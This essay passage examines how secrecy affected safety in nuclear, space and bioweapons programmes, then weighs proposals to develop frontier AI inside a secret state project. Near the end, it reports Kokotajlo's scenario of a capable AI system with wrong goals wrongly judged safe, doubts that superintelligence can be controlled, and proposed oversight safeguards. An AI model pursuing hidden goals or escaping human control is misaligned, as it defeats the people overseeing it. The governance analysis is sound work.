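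The deliberate secrecy was the requirement to encrypt the crew's pictures, which blurred them. The structural secrecy came from dividing the work between the crew and the engineers in Houston. The astronauts could see the damage clearly but were not experts on the tiles, while the engineers had only the blurred pictures and their experience of earlier flights, when tile damage had needed only routine repair. The engineers told the crew that this damage looked no worse. Better pictures might have changed their minds, but because they expected minor damage, they could have misread those too.

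*Secrecy and safety in complex technological systems*, a blog post, goes further and suggests that a fuller study of the 1988 damage to *Atlantis* might have helped save *Columbia*. Perhaps it would have, but encrypting the pictures cannot have hidden the lesson for long, because NASA engineers could examine every damaged tile once *Atlantis* had landed. *Columbia*'s managers also had records of foam striking the shuttle on many unclassified flights. They had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem, which Vaughan's theory explains better than classification does.

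### Authoritarian rule and slow bombs

All these studies examine the inner workings of a few organisations, mostly American ones. Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) compares whole countries' success in building a nuclear weapon, so its evidence concerns quality failures, not accidents. It still bears on the combined claim because many of these programmes were highly secret and answered to a ruler whom nobody could refuse.

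McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) discuss his findings and print his reply in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*. All seven countries that tried to build a bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in seven years on average. Ten countries have tried since 1970, and only three of them had succeeded when he wrote, after 17 years on average. Iran, one of the ten, had not finished. If the ten successes had been distributed randomly among the 17 projects, the probability that all seven early projects would succeed was less than 1 per cent. The slowdown is therefore probably real, although these figures do not explain it.

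Hymans attributes the success or failure of nuclear weapons programmes to how they are managed. In his view, nuclear scientists work well when they have enough resources, control their own work and believe in the project. States with strong legal institutions tend to let them work this way. Where power depends on personal loyalty to a ruler, leaders tend to interfere, and the scientists lose their professional commitment. His main example of failure is Iraq under Saddam Hussein, whose son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over the programme in 1987 and imposed stifling political control. His main example of success is China, where General Nie Rongzhen protected the scientists from political interference and the first test took place in 1964.

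The reviewers admired the book but questioned how well the cases supported its argument. Gaurav Kampani pointed out that Saddam mostly left his scientists alone between 1981 and 1987, and they still achieved little. He put more of the blame on the programme's scientific leader, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who compartmentalised information, stopped scientists from discussing their work across groups, and preferred his own approach to enriching uranium over a proven one. Iraq also lacked skilled staff and industry. Yet it made chemical and biological weapons and ballistic missiles under the same ruler. Kampani added that the institutions that would normally check scientists' claims do not oversee a secret nuclear programme, so a political leader cannot easily tell whether the scientists are making progress.

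Matthew Fuhrmann objected that Hymans's argument about management rests mostly on two detailed cases, Iraq and China, which may not represent the others. The Soviet Union does not fit the broad pattern, since it was a dictatorship whose programme was the second most efficient in history. Spies such as Fuchs helped Soviet physicists, but Hymans's own explanation was that Soviet leaders had respected the programme's autonomy. Fuhrmann also thought Hymans had dismissed other explanations too quickly, such as how badly a country's leaders wanted the bomb, as American leaders did when they built their first one during a world war.

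Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies but do not determine the outcome. He accepted Kampani's summary that personal rule alone is not enough to make a programme fail, and called his own numerical measure of state institutions "very crude". That leaves the more modest finding that interference by powerful rulers often slows a difficult technical project, but that a capable manager can sometimes keep them out.

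North Korea's progress since 2012 has weakened even this version of the argument. In an interview with The Diplomat that year, Hymans said that the Kim family's authoritarian style had greatly slowed the country's progress, and that the country had no operational nuclear arsenal. By the end of 2017 it had tested a much more powerful device and flown missiles of intercontinental range. Authoritarian management may explain why the programme was slow at first, but not why it then advanced so quickly under the same family.

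Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar conclusion about biological weapons in a 2012 article and a book, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argued that making these weapons depends on practical skills that scientists learn by working together and cannot fully write down, and that compartmentalisation prevents this learning. The Soviet programme divided its work among closed institutes, while American scientists at Fort Detrick, Maryland, cooperated more freely until the United States ended its programme in 1969. When the Soviet military moved anthrax production to Kazakhstan after the Sverdlovsk accident, the new plant needed experienced people as well as written instructions from older sites.

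If the skill of growing a microbe is hard to pass on, the skill of handling it safely probably is too. But her argument, like Hymans's, depends on a few programmes that outsiders know a good deal about, and these would not include a secret programme that succeeded and stayed hidden. The programmes differed in money, equipment and legal status as well as in secrecy. The Soviet programme built plants that could produce anthrax by the tonne, despite its closed institutes.

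## What outside inspection found, 1988 to 2026

For four decades, the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Department of Energy ordered American nuclear warheads and also decided whether the plants that made them were safe. They owned the plants and hired companies to run them. By the late 1970s a civil power station needed a licence from the separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but a reactor that made plutonium for bombs did not. The department paid the companies' costs and covered most of their legal liabilities, so an accident did them little financial harm.

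After Chernobyl, the department asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine its reactors. The academy's panel reported in 1987 that officials relied almost entirely on the department's contractors to find safety problems. In 1988, congressional investigators obtained a memo from Du Pont, which ran the reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. The memo listed 30 serious incidents since the 1950s. Du Pont said it had reported them to the department's local office, but officials in Washington had not heard of many of them. Those officials attributed this to a habit, dating from the Manhattan Project, of treating any news of an accident as harmful to national security.

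### The raid on Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, shaped plutonium into warhead cores. After a large fire there in 1969, Edward Martell, a chemist at a nearby atmospheric research centre, took his own soil samples and found plutonium outside the fence. Nobody had warned the people who lived downwind. The Atomic Energy Commission confirmed the contamination but said most of it came from leaking waste drums rather than the fire.

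For years the Department of Energy argued that the federal law on hazardous waste did not apply to its weapons plants. A judge rejected this argument in a 1984 case about Oak Ridge, which opened the plants to prosecution. On 6 June 1989 more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats. They got in by telling managers they had come to discuss a threat from environmental extremists.

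The agents suspected that Rockwell, the contractor, was secretly burning waste at night in an incinerator that was supposed to be shut. Prosecutors never proved this, but Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Plutonium work had stopped in late 1989 because of safety problems, and it never resumed. Engineers estimated that about 28 kilograms of plutonium dust had collected in the ventilation ducts, enough for several bombs. Too much of it in one place could have started a chain reaction.

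Secrecy kept neighbours and regulators away from Rocky Flats for a long time, but it did not hide the plant's condition from the people who ran it. They had a production target, and nobody above them put safety first. A criminal investigation was a clumsy remedy because it could lead to Rockwell's punishment for breaking waste law but could not provide guidance on cleaning ducts.

### Advice without orders

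Congress had already created a more suitable inspector, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), in 1988. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) traces its creation to accidents at civil reactors, which had made lawmakers doubt that the department could police itself. The board began work in 1989. By law, the president appoints and the Senate confirms its five members, all experts in nuclear safety. No more than three may belong to the same party.

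The board has about 110 staff to oversee roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, and its inspectors work permanently at five of those sites. The inspectors are cleared to see secret material but do not answer to the department. The board publishes their weekly reports, so the public can learn about problems such as a blocked drain or a failed alarm while classified information stays secret.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can investigate any practice that might endanger workers or the public, and it can send the Energy Secretary a formal recommendation, which it must publish. The Secretary must reply in writing but may reject the advice, as happened with a 2019 recommendation on tritium plants at Savannah River. The board cannot write regulations, fine a contractor or order a plant to stop work. Congress also excluded weapons design and all of Naval Reactors from its remit.

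A dispute over the plutonium building at Los Alamos shows how much the board can still achieve. In 2009 the board drew attention to the laboratory's own calculation that an earthquake followed by a fire could give someone at the site boundary more than 100 times the department's guideline dose of 25 rem, which is itself many times the yearly limit for a radiation worker. The department had approved the analysis anyway. After the board issued a formal recommendation, the department agreed to act, and the laboratory removed combustible material, moved plutonium into stronger containers and began to reinforce the building. By 2011 the laboratory calculated a dose just under the guideline, although the board thought the true figure was several times higher.

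The alarming number was already in an official document, so the board did not uncover a secret, but it made a cabinet secretary answer for the number in public. The Drell panel's findings on warheads had a similar effect a year after the board opened. In both cases, outsiders succeeded using facts that cleared insiders had long had.

The board has had its own failings. In 2017 its chairman privately proposed that the White House abolish it. Reviews in 2018 found that feuding among its members had damaged morale and made others doubt that the board could do its job. By September 2025, GAO judged that the board had fully dealt with 36 of 41 recommendations for better management.

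### One member and eight refusals

By then the board had hardly any members. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) said the board had not been fully staffed since before the pandemic, and that a retirement in January 2025 left it with two members, one short of a quorum. According to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025), the acting chairman's term ended that October, leaving Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, as the only member. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum the board would lose the power to make formal recommendations. Its staff could still inspect and give advice.

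*U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) mentions an October report on the same plutonium building at Los Alamos. That month the board also finished an investigation at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. Workers had complained about how the plant checked the quality of parts that keep warheads safe during assembly, and the board identified 19 possible improvements.

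The department then began to restrict the DNFSB's access. In July, the DNFSB (2025) had told Congress that the department had not refused any of its written requests in the previous six months. In January, the DNFSB (2026) reported delays but still no formal refusals. By 10 July, the DNFSB (2026) had listed eight explicit refusals and called its access problems the most significant in its history.

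Several of the refusals followed a memo of 10 March 2026, in which two senior officials told field offices to pass upwards any request that might exceed the board's authority. The officials argued that the board only advises, that it has no authority over civil or non-nuclear buildings, and that the law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from its functions. They also wanted to keep draft rules and internal deliberations private.

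In its reply, the DNFSB (2026) pointed out that the officials had omitted the next sentence of the law, which gives the board any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work. The department had tried to restrict access in 2018, and Congress responded by allowing the Secretary to refuse only people who lack a clearance or do not need the access for their duties. The board also rejected some officials' claim that its lack of a quorum excused unanswered requests, because the department's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. The board has the better case on the wording of the law. The department's complaint about buildings outside the board's remit is more reasonable, but the board says the deletions made on those grounds also hide information about buildings it oversees.

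One review, of electrical testers at Pantex, has stopped altogether. Workers connect the testers to warheads that contain high explosive. A faulty tester could send current where it should not go, the danger that led Sandia to invent strong links. The board's staff asked for 33 documents about the testers and held two meetings with the weapons laboratories and the plant. On 11 March, a day after the memo, officials paused their cooperation while they considered whether the board had the right to ask about the testers.

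According to the board, officials justified the eight refusals by calling documents "pre-decisional" or internal, or by saying that a meeting was unsuitable for the board, and never by citing classification. The board's staff have the clearances to see nuclear secrets, but officials in a chain of command can exclude them on other grounds. The refusals make it harder for anyone outside the department to tell whether the plants have become less safe, at a time when production is increasing, though they do not show that safety has declined.

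Other checks have weakened in the same period. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the department sent home most of its federal nuclear-security staff while contractors kept working. The DNFSB (2026) later advised it to prepare better for another shutdown. In August 2026 the department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four, and presented the change as a move from checking procedures to judging results. In a letter to the department's inspector general, published in November by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators objected that the changes ended standardised reporting of incidents and injuries.

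Late that month, the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site, where scientists carry out underground experiments with plutonium and explosives, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's*.

### The A-12 and the missing readers

Bad news about the Navy's A-12 programme did not reach the people with the power to act on it, whereas the board has seen plenty of bad news but cannot order anyone to act. The Navy developed the A-12, a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers, as a special access programme. In January 1988 it gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a fixed-price contract with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion, and the companies would have to pay any development costs above that.

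The aircraft became too heavy, by about 8,000 pounds according to most accounts. Weight matters especially on a carrier because a heavier aircraft lands faster and puts more strain on the cables that stop it. The builders had little experience of making large structures from the composite materials that stealth required, and every redesign caused delays and added expense. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney assured Congress that the programme was in good shape. On 1 June the builders told the Navy that they would miss the first-flight date and exceed the cost ceiling by more than they could afford.

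The warning signs were already in the regular reports that contractors on large programmes send the Pentagon, which compare the work finished with the money spent. If a company has spent $120 million on work it budgeted at $100 million, an analyst can project the same 20% overrun across the whole contract. Such projections are usually reliable once a programme is well under way, because late work seldom becomes cheaper.

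But secrecy limited who could read these reports. According to published accounts, some cost specialists on the Secretary of Defense's own staff got access late or not at all. In the spring of 1990, one who did have access forecast a large overrun, but his superiors did not pass it on to Cheney.

The Navy asked Chester Paul Beach, one of its senior lawyers, to investigate. He reported in November 1990 that the Navy's own analyst had also foreseen the overrun, and that the programme manager had given superiors an estimate from the most optimistic end of her range. Beach blamed a culture in which managers felt obliged to report success, and did not conclude that anyone had set out to deceive. He predicted that the same thing would happen in other programmes. The Navy censured two officers, and a third retired early. Cheney cancelled the A-12 on 7 January 1991, after the government had spent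 more than $2 billion without getting any aircraft. He said that nobody could tell him what it would cost.

A comparison with two other aircraft suggests that the A-12 failed more because of its fixed-price contract than because of secrecy. The Navy's P-7 patrol aircraft was not secret, but Lockheed was building it in the same years under the same kind of contract. Lockheed also ran far over its price, and the Navy cancelled the aircraft in July 1990. The Air Force's F-117 stealth fighter was at least as secret as the A-12, yet it entered service in 1983, five years after the government approved it. The A-12's fixed price encouraged the companies to bid too low, and then gave them and the Navy's managers reasons to hope that the numbers would improve.

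Secrecy probably made the failure last longer. Lockheed announced its overrun about a year after winning its contract, while the A-12 companies took almost two and a half years. Secrecy may have harmed the design too. In court, the companies argued that the government knew from its other stealth aircraft how hard the work would be and withheld that knowledge from them. No court decided whether this was true, because the evidence was secret. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that when secrecy prevents a fair hearing of such a defence, courts should leave both sides in the position they were in before the lawsuit. The parties settled in 2014. The A-12 harmed no one, so it is evidence about quality failures rather than safety failures, but a report about a cracked wing could have met the same obstacles as a report about costs.

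### The Moynihan Commission

Six years after the cancellation, a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued more generally that secrecy causes mistakes. Congress had asked it to review the whole classification system, and its twelve members, from both parties, reported unanimously in March 1997. They treated secrecy as a form of government regulation whose rules and costs the public cannot see. About three million officials and contractors could classify information, and few faced any penalty for classifying too much.

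The commissioners concluded that excessive secrecy leaves policymakers poorly informed and prevents the public from holding them to account. A secret estimate has fewer critics than a published one, so an error in it can go uncorrected longer. Moynihan's favourite example was from the late 1940s, when Army codebreakers were reading Soviet messages that helped expose spies such as Klaus Fuchs. He argued that the Army never told President Truman, though some historians doubt that Truman knew so little.

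The commission wanted to reduce secrecy, not abolish it, because it thought officials would protect fewer secrets better. It proposed a law to limit classification, but Congress never passed it. The commission's cases mostly concerned spying and foreign policy, and it did not measure accident rates. Its report supports the view that secrecy protects errors, but cannot show how often secret errors injure people.

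### Six warheads on the wrong wing

Wider access would not have prevented a mistake at Minot Air Force Base, North Dakota, on 29 August 2007. The Air Force was retiring a type of cruise missile and flying the missiles by bomber to Barksdale, Louisiana, in sets of six, each set on a pylon under a wing. All of the missiles should have carried dummy warheads, but the six on one pylon carried real nuclear warheads.

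Planners had replaced one pylon with another on the official schedule, but the crew that fetched the missiles worked from the old plan. Pylons with real warheads stood in the same building as pylons with dummies. Each missile had a small window for seeing what was inside, and the rules required several people to look. Neither the crew in the storage building nor the crew that towed the missiles to the aircraft did so. The bomber's navigator inspected only the pylon with the dummies.

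The bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. It flew to Barksdale the next morning and stood there for another nine hours before an unloading crew noticed the warheads. Nobody knew the warheads were missing for about a day and a half.

A nuclear explosion was very unlikely, because the warheads had insensitive explosive and modern safety devices. The greater danger was that someone might have stolen a warhead, or that a crew who did not know what they were carrying might have dropped the missiles in an emergency. The incident was a security failure as well as a near miss. The checks failed together because each crew assumed the previous one had looked, so adding another crew would not have helped much.

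A Defense Science Board task force led by retired general Larry Welch found that the Air Force's attention to nuclear work had declined for more than a decade, as its best people and its commanders moved to conventional missions. Inspectors visited the bomb wing regularly but usually gave notice, so they saw crews at their most careful. The Air Force later introduced more inspections that gave crews little or no warning.

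In March 2008 the Pentagon discovered that it had sent Taiwan secret fuze assemblies for nuclear missiles instead of helicopter batteries. Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave the investigation to Admiral Kirkland Donald, a naval officer from outside the Air Force who directed Naval Reactors, the military's best-known safety organisation. Donald found that this mistake and the one at Minot had common causes, including weak standards and too little self-criticism. That June, Gates removed the Air Force's secretary and chief of staff.

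### Anthrax that was supposed to be dead

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, tests defences against biological weapons. It also supplied other laboratories with anthrax spores, supposedly dead, for developing detectors. Staff grew the spores, exposed them to gamma radiation and tested a little of each batch for survivors before shipping it. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of these samples. Investigators found that Dugway had been sending out live spores for about ten years.

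In its review that July, the Pentagon counted 86 laboratories that had received live spores. The total approached 200 once investigators included laboratories that had received samples second-hand. The laboratories were in all 50 states and several foreign countries. Some people took antibiotics as a precaution, but there is no record of anyone falling ill. Seventeen of the 33 batches that Dugway still had in stock contained live spores.

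Dugway's methods for killing spores and for checking that they were dead were both faulty. It irradiated large, concentrated batches, and a dose that kills almost every spore in a small batch may leave survivors in a large one. Laboratories had no agreed standard for the right dose. Staff also tested the batches too soon, when damaged spores might not yet have repaired themselves and started growing, and they tested too little of the material. If a sample has 20 live spores scattered at random, testing 5 per cent of it will miss them all about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰).

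The Army and the federal programme that regulates dangerous germs both inspected Dugway throughout. But federal rules stopped applying to spores once a laboratory had declared them dead, so inspectors had little reason to check whether they really were. Congressional auditors found 21 similar failures across the country between 2003 and 2015, while the programme had known of ten. A separate Army investigation criticised a dozen people, including a general who had once commanded Dugway, and described a complacent organisation.

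Secrecy explains neither failure well, because the people at Minot were allowed to look at the warheads and Dugway sent its shipments to ordinary companies. In each case, a recipient found the mistake by examining what had arrived. This supports outside inspection, provided that inspectors test the warheads or spores themselves and not just the paperwork. It also weakens the claim that hierarchical control prevents such failures, since both bases had strict procedures and the authority to enforce them.

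### Britain stops publishing

The law that Parliament passed after the Windscale fire did not cover Britain's warhead factories. Since July 1997 they have needed a licence from the civil nuclear inspectorate (Wilson 2008, *Renewing Trident*). They cannot legally operate without it, which gives the inspectors a power that the American board lacks. The inspectors published short quarterly reports, but their full assessments were classified.

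The licence did not bring quick results. Burghfield, where technicians fit explosive and nuclear parts together, was supposed to correct a list of safety shortfalls by April 2006. The deadline moved to April 2007, then to September 2007. In July 2007 a flood halted work with live warheads for months. The inspectors had found that a plant's first safety review under a licence is relatively difficult and can take longer than expected. The operators also blamed the flood. Some specialists told Wilson that many of the shortfalls could be minor defects or poor paperwork, but outsiders could not check this because the relevant assessments were secret.

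A different regulator oversees nuclear submarines and the transport and storage of warheads. It is part of the Ministry of Defence, so it is not an outside inspector. After a long freedom of information dispute, the ministry published the regulator's annual reports for the ten years to 2015. Edwards (2018), in *MoD keeps Trident’s official safety assessments secret*, counted 86 warnings of risk in them, 13 of high priority. The regulator repeatedly warned of a shortage of nuclear engineers, and in its last published report it called the lack of skilled staff the main threat to nuclear safety.

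In 2017 the ministry stopped publishing the reports. The following year a defence minister, Guto Bebb, refused to reveal even the overall safety grade for the previous three years. He said publication would affect national security, and that secrecy did not prevent independent assessment or stop officials from holding managers to account. His reasoning has some basis, since a foreign navy would like to know which British submarines lack engineers, and the regulator can still criticise the ministry in private.

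Critics told Edwards that the ministry was avoiding embarrassment. John Large, a nuclear engineer, called national security a "flimsy excuse" and said that the regulator ultimately answered to an admiral whose first duty was to keep the deterrent at sea. David Cullen, of the Nuclear Information Service, wanted Parliament to halt any activity that the ministry could not publicly show to be safe. The ministry never explained what harm ten years of published reports had done, which weakens its case. But the critics could not show that safety had deteriorated, because they could not see the reports that might have proved it.

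There is no public sign that the ministry has resumed publication, but other records have since come out. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported on files from Scotland's environmental regulator about Coulport, the depot on Loch Long where the Navy stores its Trident warheads. Old pipes had burst there several times, and in 2019 a flood carried slightly radioactive water into the loch. The regulator blamed poor maintenance, although it thought the amounts of radioactivity were too small to harm anyone. The ministry had opposed releasing the files on security grounds. Scotland's information commissioner ordered their release after deciding that releasing most of them would threaten reputations rather than national security. His ruling is some evidence for the critics, at least about those files.

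### Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five nuclear engineers. Russia's state nuclear company said the engineers had been testing a rocket engine with a radioactive power source. American officials later said a nuclear reaction had occurred while a crew was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed, where it had lain since a failed test. Russia's weather service detected short-lived isotopes of strontium and barium, which form when atoms split and are evidence of a reactor rather than a radioactive battery.

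In Severodvinsk, a city about 30 kilometres away, radiation briefly rose to as much as 16 times its normal level. The city posted a notice about the rise and then deleted it, and residents bought iodine tablets. In the following days, several Russian stations in the worldwide network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data.

Ambulances took three of the injured to a civilian hospital in Arkhangelsk. Doctors there told Russian reporters that nobody had warned them the men were contaminated, and that they had treated the men without proper protection. They said security officers later made staff sign promises to keep silent. Most of the doctors spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check every detail. But the regional government confirmed that one medical worker had traces of radioactive caesium in his body, and suggested it had come from food.

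If the doctors are right, secrecy exposed people to a hazard that a telephone call could have reduced, much as it did at Sverdlovsk forty years earlier. As far as anyone outside Russia can tell, secrecy did not cause the explosion, but Russia has published no full inquiry. In October 2025 Russia announced that its nuclear-powered cruise missile had flown about 14,000 kilometres in a successful test.

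## Proposals to put frontier AI under state secrecy and command, 2022 to 2026

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, allegedly for leaking information, predicted that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI research by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his online essay *Situational Awareness*, he expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. They would not necessarily become state employees, and he thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

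In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026). That April, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris 2025), by two founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, examined how the government could run such a project and protect it from China.

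### The case for a state project

The supporters' main concern is theft. Anyone who copies a trained AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model. Aschenbrenner argued that no private company could keep the weights from Chinese intelligence officers who had made stealing them their first priority. He thought only the state could vet and monitor the researchers closely enough and guard the data centres, and that this alone was almost sufficient reason for a government project.

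Harris and Harris spent a year on their study and interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, former intelligence operatives and special forces soldiers. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and that the data centres relied on Chinese parts that could hide spying equipment. Their chapters on security fill 26 pages, compared with seven on controlling AI and five on the chain of command. Much of their evidence comes from unnamed insiders, and they blacked out some passages, so outsiders cannot easily check it. They also cite public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms.

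Theft is a security failure, but Aschenbrenner connects it to safety. If someone steals a careful company's model weights, the public's safety depends on how careful the thief is. On this argument, secrecy makes AI safer by keeping it away from reckless people, but it does not make its builders less likely to make mistakes.

Second, he argued that elected leaders should command superintelligence, as they command the armed forces. He expected it to be such a powerful weapon that a chief executive who controlled it could overthrow the government. He pointed out that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders had restrained American governments for centuries, while the special boards that AI companies set up had failed their first test. He was probably thinking of OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and had to take him back within a week.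 But a legitimate commander can still give a dangerous order, as Marshal Nedelin did at Baikonur.

Harris and Harris want controls "analogous to the nuclear chain of command", so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. The American nuclear system is a poor model for that because, as Gibbons notes, the president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first. Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful as a warning, since the heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people.

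Aschenbrenner's argument about safety rested on competition. He suggested that a leading developer might need to delay its next training run by three months because tests of its current model looked ambiguous. A company that waited might lose its lead to another company. A single national project could accept the delay if it was far enough ahead of foreign rivals. He doubted that regulators could keep up with a technology that changed every week, and compared the task to fighting a war.

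Merging the American companies would remove the race between them, but not the race with China. Nuclear programmes with no domestic competitor still hurried because of foreign competition, and the haste contributed to the Windscale fire. Aschenbrenner admitted he was not confident that a government project would handle such decisions competently, but he thought startups would do worse. Harris and Harris acknowledged that people may be unable to control superintelligence at all, but said a project would have to balance work on control against the need for speed.

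A former researcher told Harris and Harris that some AI companies tried to stop staff from talking to officials, so the government did not know what the companies were building. If so, the companies already practise a kind of secrecy that keeps warnings from reaching officials. The government could get better information by requiring the companies to report to it, without classifying their research.

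The supporters offer little historical evidence about accidents, and none of them compares the safety record of secret programmes with that of open ones. Aschenbrenner's account of the Manhattan Project is mostly about its slow start, including the months that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited for a $6,000 grant. He also cites Boeing, which built bombers for the military before it built the 707 airliner, as evidence that civilian uses can follow a secret project. Harris and Harris rely mainly on interviews and recent spying cases. The commission borrowed the Manhattan Project's name but requested long-term contracts and priority for supplies.

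### How long a lead lasts

Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety work depends on keeping the lead. Toby Ord's 2022 study of the atomic bomb suggests this would be difficult. In September 1941 the Soviet spy John Cairncross sent Moscow a summary of the British report on how to build a bomb. According to Ord, Soviet officials had it about as early as American scientists did, possibly slightly earlier. By 1944 the head of the Soviet programme was reviewing batches of stolen documents that ran to about 3,000 pages.

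Secrecy sometimes gave information away. Soviet scientists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists began to disappear from journals. After the war, American officials removed a sentence about a problem in reactors from the second printing of their public history of the project. Soviet readers compared the two printings line by line and concluded from the missing sentence that the problem was important.

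Ord estimates that even with security as tight as Los Alamos's, an AI project's key ideas would leak between two months and two years after each breakthrough. If developers built a powerful system first and left making it safe until just before it became dangerous, rivals would be close behind when the safety work began. He concludes that researchers must work on safety while they develop the technology.

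Ord himself raises the objection that only the Soviet Union spied with such success, and that it could recruit people in the West who believed in communism. Another objection is that, in his own table of dates, the first Soviet bomb follows the American one by four years. Ideas leaked quickly, but the Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium and build the plants. By the usual estimate, spying saved the Soviet programme only one or two years.

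### A few dozen judges

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest argument against secret development in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025. He guessed that AI companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after developing it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, for fear of a public backlash, faster competition or a government order to stop.

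Under such secrecy, only a few dozen people would check whether the newest systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. The group would invite few outside experts because each one might leak information. If an employee complained to the president, who already knew about the project, the president might treat the complaint as treason. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a very capable AI system with the wrong goals that the people in charge wrongly believed to be safe.

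He compared this with the wartime physicists who calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and expected AI developers to face similar questions but rely more on guesswork and less on calculation. He proposed that companies publish the results of capability tests and a "safety case", a document explaining why the developer thinks its system is safe. He also wanted them to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to any model they used internally, and to let employees criticise the safety case in public.

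Suppose each reviewer independently has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw. Thirty reviewers would miss it about 74 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰), while 10,000 would almost certainly find it. The figures are invented, and real reviewers often share blind spots. Some flaws may be visible only to people who can examine the weights, which Kokotajlo would not release.

His proposal therefore conflicts less with Aschenbrenner's than it seems to. Both would protect the weights from theft, but they differ on whether the public should know what the systems can do and how their developers judged the risks.

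### Would openness help rivals?

Kokotajlo once believed that openness would make the race worse, and that the winner would be whoever took the fewest precautions. He changed his mind because he came to think rivals were already racing about as fast as they could. He also expected China to learn the secrets anyway, much as the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

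Ord's history gives some support to Kokotajlo's earlier view. Knowing that a bomb was possible mattered a great deal, because governments hesitated to spend so much on something that might never work. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, after learning that other countries were working on a bomb, and again after Hiroshima proved that one worked. Publishing an AI breakthrough might similarly persuade a government to spend more. But the Soviet Union learned of the other programmes in 1942 from spies, despite the secrecy. By 2026 every major government also knew that companies were trying to build AGI, so an announcement would reveal less.

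Aschenbrenner's argument against openness was that releasing superintelligence would give it to the Chinese government, hostile states and terrorists, although he expected companies to keep releasing models that were a couple of years old. This is a good argument against publishing model weights, but not against publishing a safety case that omits them.

One reader of a forum copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* replied that whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent system holds the power, and that telling the public would not change who that was. The reader added that the president could take control if the developers informed him, and that the developers would have no reliable way to combine everyone's wishes if they tried to consult them all. The reply weakens Kokotajlo's claim that openness would spread power more widely, but not his claim that more reviewers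 would find more flaws.

### Safeguards inside a national project

Some researchers have asked how to make a state project safer if one begins. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, took no position on whether the government should start one. She used semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, in which an interviewer prepares questions but can follow up unexpected answers. She proposed seven features:

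| Feature | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Required reports of dangerous capabilities, an emergency channel and protection for dissenters |
| Pause protocols | Limits beyond which work must stop, and a way for technical staff or leaders to stop it |
| Board oversight | Technical experts with legal power to approve or block major decisions |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Internal auditors, and a team that estimates risks separately from those managing them |
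| Geopolitics division | Specialists who track rivals and prepare for crises such as stolen weights |
| Verification project | Technology for checking whether countries obey a future agreement to limit AI |
| Automated research plan | Limits on how far AI systems may take over the project's own research |

Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggested copying CRITIC, the system that American intelligence agencies use to alert the president to a crisis. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. An engineer who objected to a decision could have a representative argue the case anonymously, and someone would have to resolve the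 dispute instead of just recording it.

These ideas would give engineers more power than Bob Peurifoy had when he spent years trying to get old warheads repaired. The board could also block decisions, which the American nuclear safety board cannot do. But the interviews show only what experts consider sensible, and the safeguards might not work. Congress would have to give the board legal authority, and a president in a hurry might appoint compliant members.

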